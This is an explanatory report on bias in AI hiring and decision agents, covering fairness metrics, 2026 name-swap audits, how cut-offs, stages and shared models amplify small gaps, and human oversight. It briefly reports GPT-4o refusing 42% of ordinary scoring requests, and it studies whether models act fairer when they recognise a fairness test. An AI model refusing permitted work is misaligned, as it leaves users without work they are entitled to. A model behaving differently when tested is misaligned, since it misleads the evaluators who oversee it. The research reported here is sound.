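# Biased AI Agents and Human Review: How Small Biases Grow When Agents Act, and What Checks Catch Them

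## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on a biased output?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by sending a message, changing a record or rejecting a job application. Much decision software only gives advice. A model produces a credit score, for instance, and a loan officer decides whether to approve the loan. An agent can produce the score and then send the refusal itself. If the underlying model treats some groups slightly worse than others, that bias affects people without anyone having decided to act on the model's output.

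Suppose a company receives 10,000 job applications. Its hiring agent scores each one, rejects 9,000 applicants by email and invites the other 1,000 to an interview. The score is an output, meaning information the model produces, as a ranking or a written summary of a CV would be. A low score doesn't affect an applicant while it sits unread in a database. Sending the rejection email is an action, because the agent uses the score to turn the applicant down.

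The company could also show the scores to a recruiter, who makes the decision and may ignore them. If the agent instead sends the email as soon as a score falls below a cut-off, the decision takes effect without a recruiter's review. However, EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool.

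A ranking can also exclude a candidate without anyone deciding to. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for candidates. For each job, they view about 106 CVs on average and contact about 23 people. Recruiters are unlikely to see a candidate far down the list, which has much the same effect as rejecting them.

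A high-impact action seriously affects a person's job, money, health, liberty or legal rights, or is hard to undo. For example, an agent takes a high-impact action when it rejects an applicant, but not when it reformats the applicant's CV.

### Measuring a difference between groups

Bias, for an agent like this, is a systematic difference in how it treats members of different groups that their relevant qualities do not explain. The usual starting point for measuring it is the selection rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. Suppose 5,000 of the applicants are men and 5,000 are women, and the agent invites 580 men and 420 women. The selection rates are 11.6% and 8.4%. Dividing one by the other gives the selection-rate ratio:

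8.4 / 11.6 = 0.72

A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. The OFCCP, the US Labor Department office that audits federal contractors, calls the same figure the "impact ratio". In its example, a ratio of 0.50 means women are selected at half the rate of men.

The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so 0.72 would count as one. It comes from 1978 hiring guidelines. In the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, EEOC (2024), a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", and a rate above it generally does not. But a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, and a smaller gap may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

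That second exception matters for agents because they handle so many cases that a gap can pass the four-fifths rule and still be too wide to put down to chance. With 1,000 invitations to give out, our hiring agent passes if it invites 445 women and 555 men, a gap of 110. If the agent had drawn names at random, a gap that wide would occur less than once in 3,000 tries.

The rule's official standing is also in doubt. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) described a plan to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The underlying statute stays in force either way. Outside the US the threshold never had legal weight, and Kaya and Bogers plot it against their Danish data only as an illustration.

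### Why a gap in selection rates does not settle the matter

Suppose the job requires an electrician's certificate, which 1,500 of the men and 1,000 of the women hold. Ignoring sex, the agent invites 34% of the certificate holders and, by mistake, 2% of everyone else. It then invites 510 + 70 = 580 men and 340 + 80 = 420 women. These are the same numbers as before, with the same ratio of 0.72, but the agent has treated equally qualified people alike. If 1,250 men and 1,250 women had held the certificate, the same numbers would suggest bias, because the certificate could not explain the gap.

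There are three common ways to say what equal treatment would be:

- **Equal selection rates.** The same share of each group gets an invitation. Researchers call this demographic parity.
- **Equal rates among the equally qualified.** The comparison covers only people with the same relevant qualifications.
- **Equal error rates.** The agent wrongly rejects the same share of suitable people in each group, and wrongly invites the same share of unsuitable ones.

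With a yes-or-no qualification like the certificate, the second measure is half of the third. This no longer holds when an employer judges qualifications from the CV but counts errors by how well people later do the job. If the same CV predicts different performance in the two groups, treating equal CVs equally will generally produce unequal error rates.

The conflict with equal selection rates is deeper. The table shows what happens if the company keeps its 1,000 invitations and its 2% of mistakes, but makes the agent invite 500 men and 500 women.

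| | Men, as before | Women, as before | Men, rates equalised | Women, rates equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 580 | 420 | 500 | 500 |
| Selection rate | 11.6% | 8.4% | 10% | 10% |
| Certificate holders invited | 34% | 34% | 28.7% | 42% |
| Certificate holders rejected | 66% | 66% | 71.3% | 58% |
| Others invited by mistake | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The selection rates now match, and a man with the certificate has a clearly worse chance than a woman with the certificate. No cleverer agent gets around this. Call the qualified share of a group *p* (its base rate), the share of qualified people who get an invitation *t*, and the share of unqualified people who get one *f*. The group's selection rate is

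*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups and *p* differs, the selection rates must differ unless *t* equals *f*. In that case, the agent invites qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so its scores are useless for telling them apart.

The choice of measure depends partly on why the base rates differ, which can't be determined from the formula. If women hold fewer certificates because training colleges turned them away, an agent that treats all certificate holders alike carries that discrimination forward. If fewer women wanted the trade, the case for equalising is weaker.

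An employer can calculate selection rates from its decisions and each person's group. To calculate error rates, it also needs to know who was suitable, and a company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. Sometimes even the group is unknown. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in September 2021, so that recruiters could not take it into account. Where a CV gave no gender, Kaya and Bogers inferred it from the first name. They found the same trends when they used only the CVs of people who had stated their gender.

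Their data also show how easily a headcount can mislead. Women accounted for 63.7% of the CVs in childcare, but recruiters contacted men at a higher rate. Someone who looked only at a list of contacted candidates could see many women on it and miss the gap.

### Three meanings of "bias amplification"

Bias amplification is the growth of a bias between the point where it enters a system and the outcomes people experience. People use the phrase for at least three different things, one of which involves no growth in the bias.

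The term originally described a model exaggerating a pattern in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to label photographs with an activity and the person doing it. In the training photos of cooking, 33% showed a man as the cook. When the model labelled new photos, which the researchers assumed had the same mix, it named a man as the cook in only 16% of the cooking scenes.

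The exaggeration arises because training rewards right guesses, and when a photo is unclear, guessing "woman" for a cook is right about two times in three. The increase averaged 5 percentage points across all the activities and 7.2 points for those that were already most lopsided. These figures come from 2017 image models and don't show how large the effect is in a current language model. But a hiring model that learns from past decisions could make the same kind of guess when an application is unclear. Each guess would look reasonable on its own. Zhao and colleagues could measure the exaggeration only by counting over a whole set of predictions, and their partial remedy also worked on the whole set at once.

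In the second sense, the model's bias stays the same, but the process around it increases the effect. For example, the hiring agent might score women slightly too low when only the top tenth of applicants are invited. With a cut-off that high, a small drop in scores can exclude a disproportionately large share of the women who would otherwise have cleared it. The effect can also grow if the agent passes its scores to a second agent that marks the same people down again.

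The third use is about volume. If the company runs the same hiring round a hundred times, the gap between men and women grows from 160 invitations to 16,000, but the ratio stays at 0.72. A hundred times as many people lose out, which is reason enough to worry, but the bias itself gets bigger only in the first two senses. A company can shrink the second kind of bias by changing the process around the model, while a bias spread by volume calls for a less biased model or fewer decisions by it.

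### Where people come in

A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system and steps in when needed. Kaya and Bogers, who take this distinction from earlier research, add a third category, out of the loop, for systems such as collision detection, where a person would react too slowly. They class Jobindex as in the loop because its recruiters are responsible for the final list of people they contact.

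A recruiter in the loop must approve all 9,000 of the hiring agent's rejections. At one minute each, that takes 150 hours, and people tend to pay less attention when they must approve a long run of mostly harmless actions, a problem called approval fatigue. A recruiter on the loop might watch the selection rates and halt the agent if they diverge. That takes far less time, but some rejections will already have gone out. The EDPS similarly warns that when reviewers check a sample of past decisions, the harm may come before the review, and people outside the sample may get no review at all.

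Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the largest public count of what agents do, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, in February 2026. It covers 998,481 tool calls by the agents of Anthropic's business customers. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as one database query or one sent email. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, while customer service, sales, finance and other business uses each made up a few per cent at most. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

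These reassuring numbers don't transfer well to an agent that makes decisions about people. Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. Human involvement "in some way" is also a looser standard than human approval of each decision. And an action can be high-impact without being irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so a rejection email would presumably count. Changing an applicant's status to "rejected" in a database might not, because someone could change it back, but unless someone does, the applicant still loses the interview.

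Humans were also less often involved in harder work, with some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40% of the time. However, experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a move from approving each step to active monitoring, or from in the loop to on the loop. That may well be right for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works, but a biased rejection produces no error message to alert the person monitoring the agent.

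For hiring, the more recent figures come from applicants, and they are much cruder. Michelle (2026), in *81% Of Job Seekers Rejected Without Human Contact*, reported in October on a survey in which 81% of US job seekers said they had been rejected without speaking to an interviewer. The same month, Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) covered data from Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, on 2,832 job seekers, who were willing to accept AI interviews only with human review and clear rules. A rejection without a conversation can come from an agent, a keyword filter or a recruiter who skimmed the CV, and the applicant usually cannot tell which, so the 81% should not be read as the share whom an AI turned down.

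## Do current models treat groups differently when they decide?

Many current models treat groups differently, but the differences are mostly small. In audits published in 2026, changing the name on an application usually shifted a model's rate of yes decisions by less than three percentage points, and several audits found no reliable difference. When newer models show a difference, it favours women and Black applicants more often than white men.

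Most of this evidence comes from matched-pair audits. A researcher takes one application, makes copies that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name, and compares how the model treats them. If the model shortlists one copy and rejects the other, the candidate's qualifications cannot be the reason, but chance can be, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. An audit therefore needs many pairs to distinguish bias from the noise floor, which is the difference that would appear between identical cases because the model's answers vary.

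### The latest audits found little

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on CVs for 14 jobs in India. Each CV had 80 versions, some with surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, and the rest with other surnames. Neither the scores nor the shortlisting decisions differed significantly between the two sets.

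Individual scores could still differ a lot. One model gave the same IT CV 55 points out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar, a protected-group surname, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Another model scored the protected-group surname higher, giving a legal CV 78 points as Sneha Yadav and 55 as Sneha Jha. Roy and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the scores, and random variation alone can produce such pairs without any bias against a group, though a low score can hurt an applicant whatever its cause.

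In September, a more demanding test, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), had 14 models judge appeals for financial help. When the models rated one appeal at a time, they gave minority claimants slightly higher marks, by 0.09 points on a five-point scale for Black-named claimants and 0.05 for Asian-named ones. When they ranked appeals side by side, Asian-named claimants ranked an average of 0.067 places below white-named ones, or about one place in every 15 rankings. Asian-named claimants were the only group with a statistically clear result in both directions.

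In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications from each field, paired each with 40 names and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models gave a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates.

Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. They planned 36 group comparisons, of which one or two would look significant by chance alone, so they used a stricter threshold for significance. None of the 36 met it. In hiring, Black-named candidates still got ratings 0.047 points higher than white-named ones, about half the advantage Lukk found. The shortlisting rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

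A test can also find no bias because it has too little data. The first round of hiring rankings was too small to rule out a penalty of 0.15 places for Black-named candidates, more than twice the penalty Lukk had reported for Asian-named claimants. So Vohra and Ravikiran added 12,000 more candidate placements, which let them rule out any hiring penalty above 0.052 places, including one as large as Lukk's 0.067. In all three fields, their ratings also narrowly rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's.

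The audit could not rule out a ranking penalty of 0.067 places in lending or triage, because the smallest penalties its data could exclude were 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage. Smaller biases remain possible in every area tested, and an average over five models can hide one that behaves differently. The models could also declare ties, which a company's ranking software may not allow. If part of Lukk's penalty came from forcing models to put equal candidates in order, this audit would have missed that part.

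Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, roughly twice the largest group effect, but the estimates are too uncertain to say that order matters more than group. Roy and colleagues found much stronger order effects in the opposite direction. All four of their models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. An order effect becomes a group bias if a person's place in the list depends on their group, as it may when a list is alphabetical by surname.

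### Other audits found small differences in both directions

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested how 14 models decide whether to give candidates for entry-level US jobs a phone interview. The study copied the design of a field experiment at 108 large US companies, where the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with typically white names than for those with typically Black names. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates.

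The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, showed a similar gap of 2.12 points in favour of white names. Of the 13 later models, seven favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points, and six showed no reliable gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku.

The table shows five of the models. "Not reliable" means the gap could be due to chance after accounting for the number of models tested.

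| Model | Race gap (percentage points) | Gender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 towards white names | 1.92 towards men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 towards Black names | 2.12 towards women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 towards Black names | 0.18 towards women, not reliable |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 towards Black names, not reliable | 0.03 towards women, not reliable |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.14 towards Black names, not reliable | 0.11 towards men, not reliable |

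These are net figures. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It favored the white-named candidate in 953 of those and the Black-named candidate in 443, and the difference of 510 pairs is the 2.12-point gap. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap towards Black names, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), most of which cancelled out. So a model can be quite inconsistent about individual applicants while the gap between groups stays small.

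A preference for Black or female names is as much a bias as the reverse, because either can make an applicant lose an interview over their name. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected when training discrimination out of their models, then came closer to neutral. That explanation would fit the sequence of OpenAI models, but the audit did not test it.

A smaller audit found a difference in the same direction as the newer models' gaps. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,909 decisions from four models, three of them made by Anthropic, on invented profiles in hiring, lending and triage. Each profile appeared under male and female names coded as white, Black and Hispanic. In the main analysis, four of the 34 combinations of model, field and prompt showed a group effect after correction. All four were in hiring, and in each, white-male-coded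 names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group.

The models' scores varied less between groups than when a model scored the same profile repeatedly. The variation between groups was 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation of those repeated scores.

One of the four results would nevertheless trigger the four-fifths rule. Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0% of candidates with white-male-coded names and 64.6% of those with Black-female-coded names, a selection-rate ratio of 0.77. However, the audit used only 24 hiring profiles, each judged twice, so the gap is seven decisions out of 48. The direction is also less settled than it looks from the four results. A combination that narrowly missed significance had the widest spread in the audit, with Black-male-coded names last, 4.5 points behind the top group.

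Morla and colleagues describe their prompts as steps of increasing agency. The model either decided directly, reasoned first, imagined a panel debating the case, or could say that it wanted more information. But each condition was a single call to the model and nothing was executed, so a model that asked for more information received none. The audit is about agents that act, but it therefore measures only outputs. The group differences did not grow steadily from the simplest prompt to the most elaborate.

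The preference for women also appeared outside English. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. CVs with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale, and also scored higher on "Japanese Workplace Cultural Fit", although men hold most management jobs in Japan. Claude had converted the CVs from American ones, which limits how far the result applies to real Japanese applicants. But the conversion can't easily explain the gap, because the same CVs were used for both sexes.

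Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no significant difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap because it made the male and female versions identical. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

### Do models behave better when they recognise a test?

If a model can tell that a prompt is a fairness test, its answer may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants. Lukk tried to measure this by having models divide $10,000 among several people appealing for money. In the transparent version, the appeals differed only in the names, and the typical model split the money equally every time. In the disguised version, the appeals also described different hardships, and the typical model split the money equally in only 2% of the prompts that varied race. The average gap between white-named and other claimants rose from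 $36 in the transparent version to $121 in the disguised one.

Lukk suggests that the models may have detected the audit, or that the transparent prompts resembled bias tests from their training. Lukk also considers a simpler explanation, that people with identical needs should get identical sums. Some of the increase may also be random variation. The dollar figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of who gained, so random variation makes them larger, and there is more room for it when the appeals describe different hardships.

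As a control, Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of an application that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models ranked those copies as tied every time, as they did copies with names from different racial groups. A tie is therefore not evidence that a model is hiding a racial preference.

The models identified the transparent audits as fairness tests every time when they were shown the earlier request again with a list of possible purposes, and in 89% of cases when they answered in their own words. They identified the hobby comparisons as fairness tests just as often, so the experiment cannot show whether they tied the candidates because they had recognised a test or because the candidates were equal.

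When models chose from a list, they called 70% of the disguised audit requests fairness tests, but they also did so for 74% of control requests, which contained no group comparison. Seeing the list seems to have prompted that answer. When models answered in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for only 2% of the disguised requests.

An employer learns almost nothing about bias by showing a model identical CVs side by side, because a tie is the correct answer and a model that is biased between ordinary applicants can still give it. The employer can instead have the model judge each application in a separate request, as Gao and colleagues and Morla and colleagues did in their audits. Ranking candidates of varying quality also works, provided that each group gets strong and weak applications equally often.

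### Can answers hide what actions reveal?

Some researchers argue that a model's stated views hide biases that appear once it has to choose. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) first asked GPT-4o direct questions, such as whether a person who had left home before a flood was more likely to be a man or a woman. The model could also answer "unknown". It showed a significant bias in one of the 12 combinations of situation and group type.

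They then had GPT-4o play people from those groups and make choices in character. Now the choices differed significantly between groups in 11 of the 12 combinations, by 55 percentage points on average. When the authorities advised against joining a protest, 99 of the 100 Asian characters stayed away, but every Black and Native American character joined. The older GPT-3 had shown the opposite pattern, with biased direct answers in all 12 combinations and biased choices in only two.

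This is good evidence that a model can give neutral answers about groups and still reproduce stereotypes about them. It does not show discrimination against applicants, because the model is playing a character of a given ethnicity rather than judging an applicant. The experiment measures how the model predicts such a person would behave. To test for discrimination, a researcher would keep the agent the same and change the person it judges.

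The set-up also encouraged stereotypes. GPT-4o first wrote a description of each character and was told to cover, for example, how likely that person was to evacuate. When Li and colleagues removed that instruction, the race and gender differences in the flood scenario disappeared. The "actions" were also outputs, since the model chose between two options in a text.

A follow-up from November, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, collected 506 everyday situations in which GPT-5.4 chose differently for different groups. When the researchers repeated 306 of them on two other models, the groups came out in the same order more than nine times out of ten. The count of 506 doesn't measure how common such differences are, because the researchers were looking for them. They dropped situations that showed little difference and had GPT-5.4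 write replacements.

The stereotypes could still do harm in a personal agent that guesses its user's background. When a situation offered both a formal and an informal channel, GPT-5.4 chose the formal one 40% of the time for Native American and Pacific Islander characters and 57% of the time for white, Black and Asian characters. Alexander and colleagues point out that an agent that does this might phone a clinic for one user but book online for another, leaving the first with fewer records to support a later complaint. They did not test a deployed agent.

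Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, used tasks closer to real agent work. They told three models to take on an identity, such as "Asian" or "from Africa", and then gave them multi-step tasks, including household chores in a simulation, online shopping and a card game. DeepSeek-V3's card-game score fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when it was told to be a person from Africa, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 61.7 to 37.9 when it was told to be white. On other tasks, the same identities made little difference or improved the result.

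Here the identity belongs to the agent and the outcome is how well it performs, so again no applicant is treated better or worse than another. The identities themselves may not cause all of the drop. Cao and colleagues compared each role with no role, and GPT-4o-mini played the card game worse under all six racial and regional roles, so perhaps any role would have lowered its performance. The result is a good reason not to give a working agent an irrelevant identity, but it doesn't show how that agent would treat the people it makes decisions about.

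A small part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit is the most direct test of whether acting changes how a model treats applicants. They had the models submit decisions through a software function, as an agent would, and again found no significant gap. But the estimated gap for shortlisting was 1.5 percentage points, plus or minus 2.7, so the test could have missed a modest difference. None of these audits let a model work through a whole hiring process and send the rejections.

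### Why the audits disagree

The direction of the bias an audit finds can depend on whether it tests hiring or pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), which is based on a 2024 thesis, studied older models such as LLaMA 2 and GPT-4. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, but most of them recommended lower pay for her. An audit of hiring alone would have correctly found a bias towards women but missed the bias towards men in most models' pay recommendations.

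Model generation explains less than Gao and colleagues' results suggest, because their older generation consists of one model. Lukk lists a 2023 audit in which Claude 2.0, a model from the same year, already favoured disadvantaged groups. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry tested, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. Models have clearly changed since 2023, but an employer can't infer the direction of a model's bias from its release date. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B came out within four months of each other, and only the smaller one favoured Black names.

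A name also suggests social class and familiarity as well as race, and a name-based audit can't separate their effects. When Morla and colleagues had two models judge the names on their own, one took the Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 70% of ratings and the other in 100%, so any effect of those names may reflect assumptions about immigration. An audit that changes only the name would also miss bias triggered by other clues in a real application, such as a college, a club or a way of writing. Lukk cites research in which models expressed positive views of African Americans but made negative associations when dialect was the only clue to race.

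*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models can favour CVs they wrote themselves over equivalent ones written by people or other models. The experiment started from 2,245 CVs that people wrote before generative AI was widely used. This preference could disadvantage applicants who don't use AI, or who use a different model from the employer's. Name-based audits wouldn't detect it, because these groups don't have distinctive names. If some groups use these tools less than others, the preference would also widen the gaps between them.

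Most audits give models far less context than a company would. Gao and colleagues gave the models an employer, a job title, a location and a date, but no list of requirements, and had them answer in one word without reasoning first. Such details can matter, since Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias worked in bare prompts but stopped working in realistic ones. A company's agent would have the full job description, the company's hiring rules and perhaps notes on earlier candidates, so its bias could be larger or smaller than the figures here, or favour a different group.

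## How can a small bias produce a large difference in outcomes?

A small bias can produce a large difference in outcomes when an agent selects only the top few scorers, or when several stages each add a penalty. It can also do more damage when one model replaces many recruiters, or when many employers rely on the same model. None of these effects requires a feedback loop, in which the results of past actions become the data for later decisions. They follow largely from simple arithmetic, and researchers have observed only some of them in deployed systems.

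### Strict cut-offs

Suppose the hiring agent's scores follow a normal curve, and women score 0.2 standard deviations lower than men on average, for reasons unrelated to the job. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the gap is 2 points. The two groups' scores would still overlap heavily, and a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man 44% of the time.

The effect on selection rates depends on the cut-off. Call it *c*, measured in standard deviations above the men's average. The share of men who pass is 1 − Φ(*c*), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a point. The women's curve sits 0.2 lower, so the share of women who pass is 1 − Φ(*c* + 0.2). If 5% of men pass, *c* is 1.645, and the share of women who pass is

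1 − Φ(1.845) = 3.25%

The selection-rate ratio is therefore 3.25 / 5 = 0.65. The table repeats the calculation for other cut-offs.

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Selection-rate ratio | Women's rejection rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.3% | 0.99 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 86.0% | 0.96 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 3.25% | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

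The ratio falls because a normal curve thins out quickly at its upper end, so a small shift removes a large share of the few people above a high cut-off. With 1,000 invitations for 5,000 men and 5,000 women, the agent would invite about 587 men and 413 women, a ratio of 0.70.

Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, published a table of such ratios for employers planning a selection test. They also showed that chance alone can push the ratio below 0.8 in a small hiring round. If an employer hires 30 of 300 applicants, 60 of them from a minority, this happens in 24% of rounds even when the groups score equally well.

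A lenient cut-off brings the selection-rate ratio close to 1, but one group can still be turned down much more often than another. Suppose an agent flags 1% of one group's benefit claims as suspicious, and another group's risk scores run 0.2 standard deviations too high. The agent then flags 1.7% of the second group's claims, or 67% more. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to the unflagged claims would get a ratio of 0.99.

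The calculation also assumes that both groups' scores are equally spread out. If men and women had the same average but the standard deviation of women's scores was 5% smaller, the ratio at the 1% cut-off would be 0.72, and an audit that compared only averages would miss the difference. It is unclear how close current models come to a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, because audits often report gaps in points. The 0.162-point advantage that Hoffstedde and colleagues found for women's names would equal 0.2 standard deviations if applicants' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

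The best data from a deployed system come from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 4.2 million applications that 156 employers screened with pymetrics software between 2018 and 2022. The software scored people on online games and had a lenient cut-off. It recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. If scores follow a normal curve, those rates imply a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations between the two groups' average scores. With the same gap, a stricter cut-off that passed only 10% of white applicants would lower the ratio to about 0.77. That figure is a projection, and part of the gap may come from which jobs people applied for.

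The overall ratio also does not show differences between jobs. In 10.6% of the positions that Bommasani and colleagues could test, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

### Several stages in a row

Suppose the company uses four stages, each of which passes 60% of the men and 54% of the women who reach it. At each stage, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

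| | Men | Women | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 |
| Pass the CV filter | 3,000 | 2,700 | 0.90 |
| Pass the skills test | 1,800 | 1,458 | 0.81 |
| Pass the automated interview | 1,080 | 787 | 0.73 |
| Make the shortlist | 648 | 425 | 0.66 |

Across the four stages, the final ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66. This multiplication always holds if each stage's ratio counts only the people who reached that stage, but some stages may add no new penalty. If all four reuse one score, only the strictest cut-off matters. In an agent chain, where each agent uses what the earlier ones produced, the second agent might pass on the first one's score, or it might read the CV again and mark the same people down a second time.

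A later stage can undo an earlier bias. Suppose the CV filter measures ability accurately, except that it scores every woman 0.2 standard deviations too low. It passes 2,500 men and 2,104 women. An unbiased skills test then passes the 500 men and 500 women whose ability is in the top tenth of the original applicants. The women whom the filter wrongly removed were about average and would have failed the test anyway. A real filter makes other mistakes too and would remove some women who could have passed, so the test would correct only part of the bias.

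Companies can also combine several scores into one, which can widen the gap in a less obvious way. Sackett and colleagues give a formula for the gap in an equally weighted total of *k* scores, where *d* is the gap in each score and *r* is the average correlation between the scores:

combined gap = (sum of the *d*s) / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*)

Adding scores together can widen a gap between men and women, because the scores' random variation partly cancels out while the penalty they share does not. If four uncorrelated scores each place women 0.2 standard deviations below men, the combined gap is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4 standard deviations. When 10% of men pass, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's drops from 0.69 with one score to 0.46 with all four. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, less of the variation cancels out, so the combined gap is only 0.25 and the ratio is 0.62.

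There is little field evidence on whether bias grows from stage to stage. Bommasani and colleagues saw pymetrics's recommendations but not what hiring managers did with them, and the name-based audits tested single decisions. The 0.66 is therefore a calculated figure, and it is unclear whether bias grows this way in practice.

### One model in place of many recruiters

Suppose 100 recruiters share the 10,000 applications equally. Some favour men and some favour women, typically by 2 percentage points. If these leanings are independent and centre on zero, their average will typically be about

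2 / √100 = 0.2 percentage points

At an overall selection rate of 10%, that means roughly 505 invitations for one sex and 495 for the other. A single model that favours men by 2 points would invite 550 men and 450 women, a ratio of 0.82, and handling more applications would not shrink the gap. The recruiters' biases still harm individuals, because a woman whose recruiter favours men gains nothing from another recruiter who favours women.

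Human biases don't average out to zero, because recruiters live in the same society and share many of its prejudices. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites an average gap of 2.1 points against Black applicants in the field experiment at 108 US companies, somewhat more than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues report. If 100 recruiters share a bias of 2.1 points, their average stays near 2.1, however much they differ individually. A model with a 2-point bias in the same direction would barely change the overall outcome, and many current models have a smaller bias or one in the opposite direction.

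Some employers are more biased than others. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of field data in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. A Black applicant turned away by one of those firms could still find a less biased employer. If every firm used the same model in the same way, the applicant would face the same bias at all of them.

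One advantage of consistency is that it makes bias easier to measure. A recruiter who sees 50 men and 50 women and invites 10% of them will typically show a gap of about 6 points by chance, which would hide a bias of 2 points. For a model that sees 5,000 of each, chance typically produces a gap of only 0.6 points. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) likewise suggest in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm.

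### Many employers using the same model

Now suppose the 10,000 applicants all apply to ten employers, each of which rejects 80% of them. If the employers decide independently, the share rejected by all ten is

0.8¹⁰ = 10.7%

or about 1,070 people. If all ten use an identical screener, they reject the same 8,000 people every time. Each employer looks exactly as selective as before, so an audit of any one of them would not reveal the difference.

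*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can hurt employers as well, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared ranking. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does, yet the two hires would be better overall if both firms used their own. This is because a second firm that uses the shared ranking repeats its mistakes, while one with its own ranking assesses the candidates independently.

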